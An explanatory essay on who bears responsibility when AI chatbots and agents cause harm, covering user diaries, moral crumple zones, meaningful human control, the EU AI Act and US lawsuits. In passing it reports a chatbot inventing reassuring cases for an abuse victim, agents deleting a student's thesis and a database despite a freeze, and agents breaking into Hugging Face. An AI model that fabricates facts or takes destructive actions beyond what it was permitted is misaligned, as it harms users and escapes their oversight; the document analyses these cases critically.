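Some users think they are responsible for bad outcomes because they feel in control. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 adults who regularly used chatbots for emotional support. Participants kept a diary for two weeks and were then interviewed. In the interviews, 21 described having control over their conversations, and many thought this made users primarily responsible for bad outcomes. One participant found it "tricky for the AI to be responsible" and put most of the responsibility on the person, since nobody had forced them to use it.

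That reasoning compares only the user and the AI, leaving out the company that trained the model and wrote its standing instructions. Other participants considered the companies, and one complained that they "aren't held responsible all the time".

The participants' sense of control had some basis. Seventeen described learning to shape the chatbot's replies by giving feedback, adding context or improving their prompts. One felt "unseen" by the chatbot, changed the prompt and felt "more seen" in the next diary entry, though one better conversation is weak evidence that the new prompt helped.

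Another participant's chat shows how little of a reply the user may control. This person had cut off contact with an abusive relative and was afraid of being found. The chatbot assured them that it had seen many people in the same situation and that none of their abusers had found them. It had invented these cases, and the participant hadn't asked for any. If they had dropped a precaution because of that reply, their general control over the conversation would be a poor reason to blame them.

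Users do control whether they believe the reply, and most participants said they judged the validity of responses for themselves. But someone who cannot check a claim about other people's abusers can only believe it or ignore it.

Volpato and colleagues warn that most participants answered the question about responsibility with a generic user in mind, and might answer differently about harm to themselves. The participants were also frequent users who mostly valued their conversations with AI. The interviews show that some people conclude from "I lead the conversation" that "users are responsible", but they don't show how many would still do so after a serious loss.

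### Who absorbs the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation.

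One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but the control room's design had misinformed them, and managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters.

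Elish also examines how regulators certify autopilots, which count as working correctly if they give the pilot a specified time to take over in an emergency. If the handover then goes badly, as it did on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, only the pilot can have failed under this standard.

A permission prompt could work the same way. If a company counts the prompt as working whenever it appears, it treats every dangerous command the user approves as the user's error. That would be an odd conclusion to draw about a prompt like the one in Anthropic's study, which most testers approved.

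Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could not see the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated.

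Agents that delete files get plenty of immediate publicity, but users haven't always been blamed. Several headlines about such losses blamed the agent and quoted its apology, while commenters on Reddit blamed the developer who lost 48,000 files. Blaming the agent can also protect the company, since "rogue AI" is a less awkward explanation than a missing safeguard. Elish's cases show how this kind of misplaced blame arises, but they were selected deliberately, so they can't show how common it is.

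### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Whether blame is misplaced depends on how much control someone needs before blaming them is fair. Philosophers have proposed a standard called meaningful human control, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons. The standard requires more than having a person present to press a button, since that person may lack the information or options to change what matters. Its two conditions are called tracking and tracing.

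Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and would still do so in different circumstances. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have misclassified a husky in the snow because it was tracking the snow.

The agent that deleted a student's thesis along with 30 old drafts made a similar mistake. She wanted files deleted if they were out of date, but the agent chose them by the word "draft". Both criteria fit the 30 old drafts, so a trial run on those files would have gone perfectly. The agent failed the tracking condition from the start, but this only became visible when it deleted the thesis, which was named "draft_final".

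The tracing condition extends the idea behind the drunk-driving example to systems that many people build and use. At least one of these people must understand what the system can do and how it may affect the world, and recognise that others may hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the agent's developers know that it sometimes judges files by name, but think checking is the user's job. The student accepts that her files are her responsibility, but assumes that the agent reads each one before deleting it. Nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that the condition requires, which leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

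A warning could close that gap. If the student understood from it that the agent goes by file names, her decision to run the agent without a copy would make her responsible for the loss, even though the agent would be no better at its job. This is a reason to be careful with tracing as a design goal, because a company can meet it by shifting responsibility to a well-informed user. The philosophers also put a duty on designers. They say users should check that a system will let them do what they ought to do, so designers must not make that check unduly difficult.

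A snapshot would help with tracking because the standard applies to the people and software together. With a snapshot, the system as a whole responds to the student's wish to keep her thesis, even though the agent didn't.

A tool can meet the standard for meaningful human control without its user having much actual control. The reasons that the system tracks can be those of a designer or lawmaker instead of the user's, and the person who understands it can be an engineer the user will never meet. For example, an agent whose developers deliberately stopped it from deleting anything could meet both conditions while leaving the student unable to clear out her drafts.

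### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. It divides the duties between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it. These are the main duties that bear on overtrust and control, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

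| Provision | Requirement | Mainly affects | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers support the AI literacy of their staff | Beliefs | February 2025 |
| Article 13 | Providers tell deployers about accuracy, known risks and oversight measures | Beliefs | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 14(4)(a) to (c) | Overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of over-reliance and interpret its output | Beliefs | December 2027 or August 2028 |
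| Article 14(4)(d) and (e) | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system | Control | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26(2) | Deployers choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Both | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Only Article 4 applies to systems that aren't high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers stay aware of "automation bias", the Act's term for the tendency to over-rely on a system. Overseers who are aware of this tendency may still over-rely on the system, and Article 14 doesn't require providers to show that overseers catch errors.

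The strictest oversight rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, such as from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. If each person caught 80 per cent of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 96 per cent. The benefit would be much smaller if both people tended to misjudge the same images.

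Article 14 also requires a "stop" button or similar procedure, where appropriate and proportionate, to halt the system in a safe state. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* argues that this treats stopping an agent as straightforward, and that Article 14 relies on human attention when agents need technical measures such as anomaly detection and automatic logs. The criticism fits an agent that can delete 500 files a second. It is less fair to the Act as a whole, because Article 12 requires automatic logs and Article 15 mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. Halting in a "safe state" also requires more than a working button, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a folder may leave its files split between two locations.

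High-risk agents may also struggle to comply if their behaviour drifts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that they can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements when nobody can trace the drift. This resembles the tracing condition, but failure here puts the provider in breach of the law and doesn't just leave a gap in responsibility.

The dates in the table come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They postponed many of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.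 High-risk systems on the market by those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, which had required companies to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Companies must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they needn't guarantee any particular level for any individual, according to the consolidated law as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. It is unclear how much protection this removes. In the experiment with AI writing assistants, people who had learned more about the tool left more errors in their letters, so training that only explains how AI works may not have made anyone better at overseeing it. Training people to find errors might be more useful, and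 the amended article still allows it.

### Assistants and agents outside the high-risk rules

Most tools people use to write, code or tidy files fall outside the high-risk rules. A system is high-risk if it belongs to certain regulated products, such as some machines and medical devices, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. These uses include selecting job applicants, evaluating students and helping to run critical infrastructure. A system intended for a listed use can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply if the system profiles people.

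The wording of the Act suggests that ChatGPT and Copilot aren't automatically high-risk just because someone could use them for one of these purposes. DLA Piper (2026) says organisations regularly ask about this. The classification depends on the purpose the provider gives in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The law firm Freshfields reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, providers can't avoid the classification merely by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of service. The Commission consulted on the draft until July 2026, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

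A deployer can also turn an ordinary assistant into a high-risk system. An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants may take on the provider's duties as well as its own. The system would still be high-risk if a manager approved each ranking. According to Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines treat human involvement as something the Act requires of high-risk systems, not as a factor in whether a system is high-risk.

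The AI Act covers agents under the same rules as other AI systems, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, adamleonsmith uses two agents built the same way to show that an agent's purpose matters more than its technology. The one that screens CVs is high-risk, while the one that summarises meeting notes has to meet only the transparency rules.

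The agents that deleted Lemkin's database, PocketOS's volume and Baude's lecture notes were doing work that isn't on the list, so Article 14 would probably not have applied even if the losses had happened in Europe after 2027. Emotional support is a less obvious example, because the list does include emotion recognition. But the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so a chatbot that discusses someone's feelings in typed messages doesn't qualify on that basis.

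People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes have no duties as deployers. That is sensible, since few families could appoint a trained overseer for the AI they use at home. But Article 13 is also written for deployers, so it doesn't guarantee a personal user any information about accuracy.

Other parts of the Act still apply to these tools, including bans on harmful manipulation and, since August 2026, transparency rules for systems that interact with people or generate content. Lemkin knew he was talking to an AI, but he needed to know that his freeze was only an instruction.

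### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies give governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because having a human reviewer makes the algorithms appear safe.

For example, suppose a benefits agency is considering a tool that would make 100 wrong decisions in every 1,000. The agency would normally reject it, but the law allows the tool if an official reviews each decision, and the agency expects the official to catch 90 of the errors. It buys the tool, and the official catches only 14, leaving 86 uncorrected errors in every 1,000 decisions. The agency wouldn't have bought the tool without the oversight rule, but when the errors are discovered, the official who approved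 them is the obvious person to blame.

The argument depends on what would have happened without the rule. If the agency would have bought the tool anyway, the official has prevented 14 errors. Green's criticism is therefore strongest where the law allows a tool only if a person oversees it, and weaker where the law adds oversight to systems already in use.

One reply is that the law can require oversight that works. Article 26 already requires overseers to have competence, authority and support. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and probability thresholds that they set in advance, and the tests must ensure that the systems meet the Act's other requirements for them. Those include effective human oversight, so on a natural reading, providers must test whether people can oversee the system. But the Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers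 must catch, so a provider could choose an easy threshold.

Such tests are feasible. If overseers saw 20 dangerous requests mixed in with ordinary work and refused all 20, the provider could be 95 per cent confident that similar people would refuse at least 86 per cent of similar requests. The test would have to include requests late in a long session, because Anthropic's testers refused far fewer of those.

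Green's proposal is close to this reply. He would require agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight, then submit that case to public review before adoption. The remaining disagreement is over what should happen without the evidence. Green's proposal would prevent the agency from going ahead, whereas a law that requires only training and authority might allow it.

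### Lawsuits, inquiries and bills

Most users of assistants and agents would have to rely on ordinary liability and consumer law. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim from Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died. The chatbot on Air Canada's website had told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but a page it linked to gave the opposite rule. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

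The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. In effect, it found that Moffatt hadn't overtrusted the chatbot, although he could have caught the error by following the link. He received about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a company's statements about its own fares, so it is less relevant to a general assistant that gets another company's fares wrong.

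California has blocked a similar excuse by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Because the statute covers users as well as developers, a user whose agent damages somebody else's property can't use this defense either. The statute doesn't determine who pays, though, because defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it, or share the fault with someone else. A user who ignored a clear warning might recover less than one who had no warning.

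The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act even if no user sues. It enforces a ban on deceptive or unfair business practices, which correspond roughly to false beliefs and weak control. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, such as whether an agent asks before deleting files. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A company accused of unfairness could reply that users might have avoided the harm by keeping backups. The case might then depend on whether ordinary users could have known they needed backups.

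In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry had produced no public finding by early December.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. OpenAI was running the agents itself, so no customer was involved. A ruling could clarify what precautions a developer must take, but it may not settle how to divide responsibility when a customer wrote the prompt.

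The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. The phrase "third parties" may exclude users, who are the most common victims in the file-deletion cases. If so, the draft would make developers liable when an agent attacks a stranger's server, but not when it deletes its own user's files.

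### One lost thesis under these rules

If the student lost her thesis in Paris in December 2026, the AI Act would give her little help. Her agent isn't high-risk, and the high-risk duties wouldn't apply yet anyway. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is more promising because it treats software as a product and covers the destruction of data that people don't use professionally, but it applies only to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It considers a product defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a court would have to decide how much protection a user may expect from an agent that deletes files.

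In California, she could sue the agent's developer, which couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. The developer could point to its warnings and to the preview she approved. If it had promised on its product page that the agent would ask for approval before every deletion, and the agent never asked, she would have a strong argument that the developer misled her. If the agent did ask, and showed her a list with "draft_final" at the end, the outcome would depend on whether an ordinary person could be expected to notice it.
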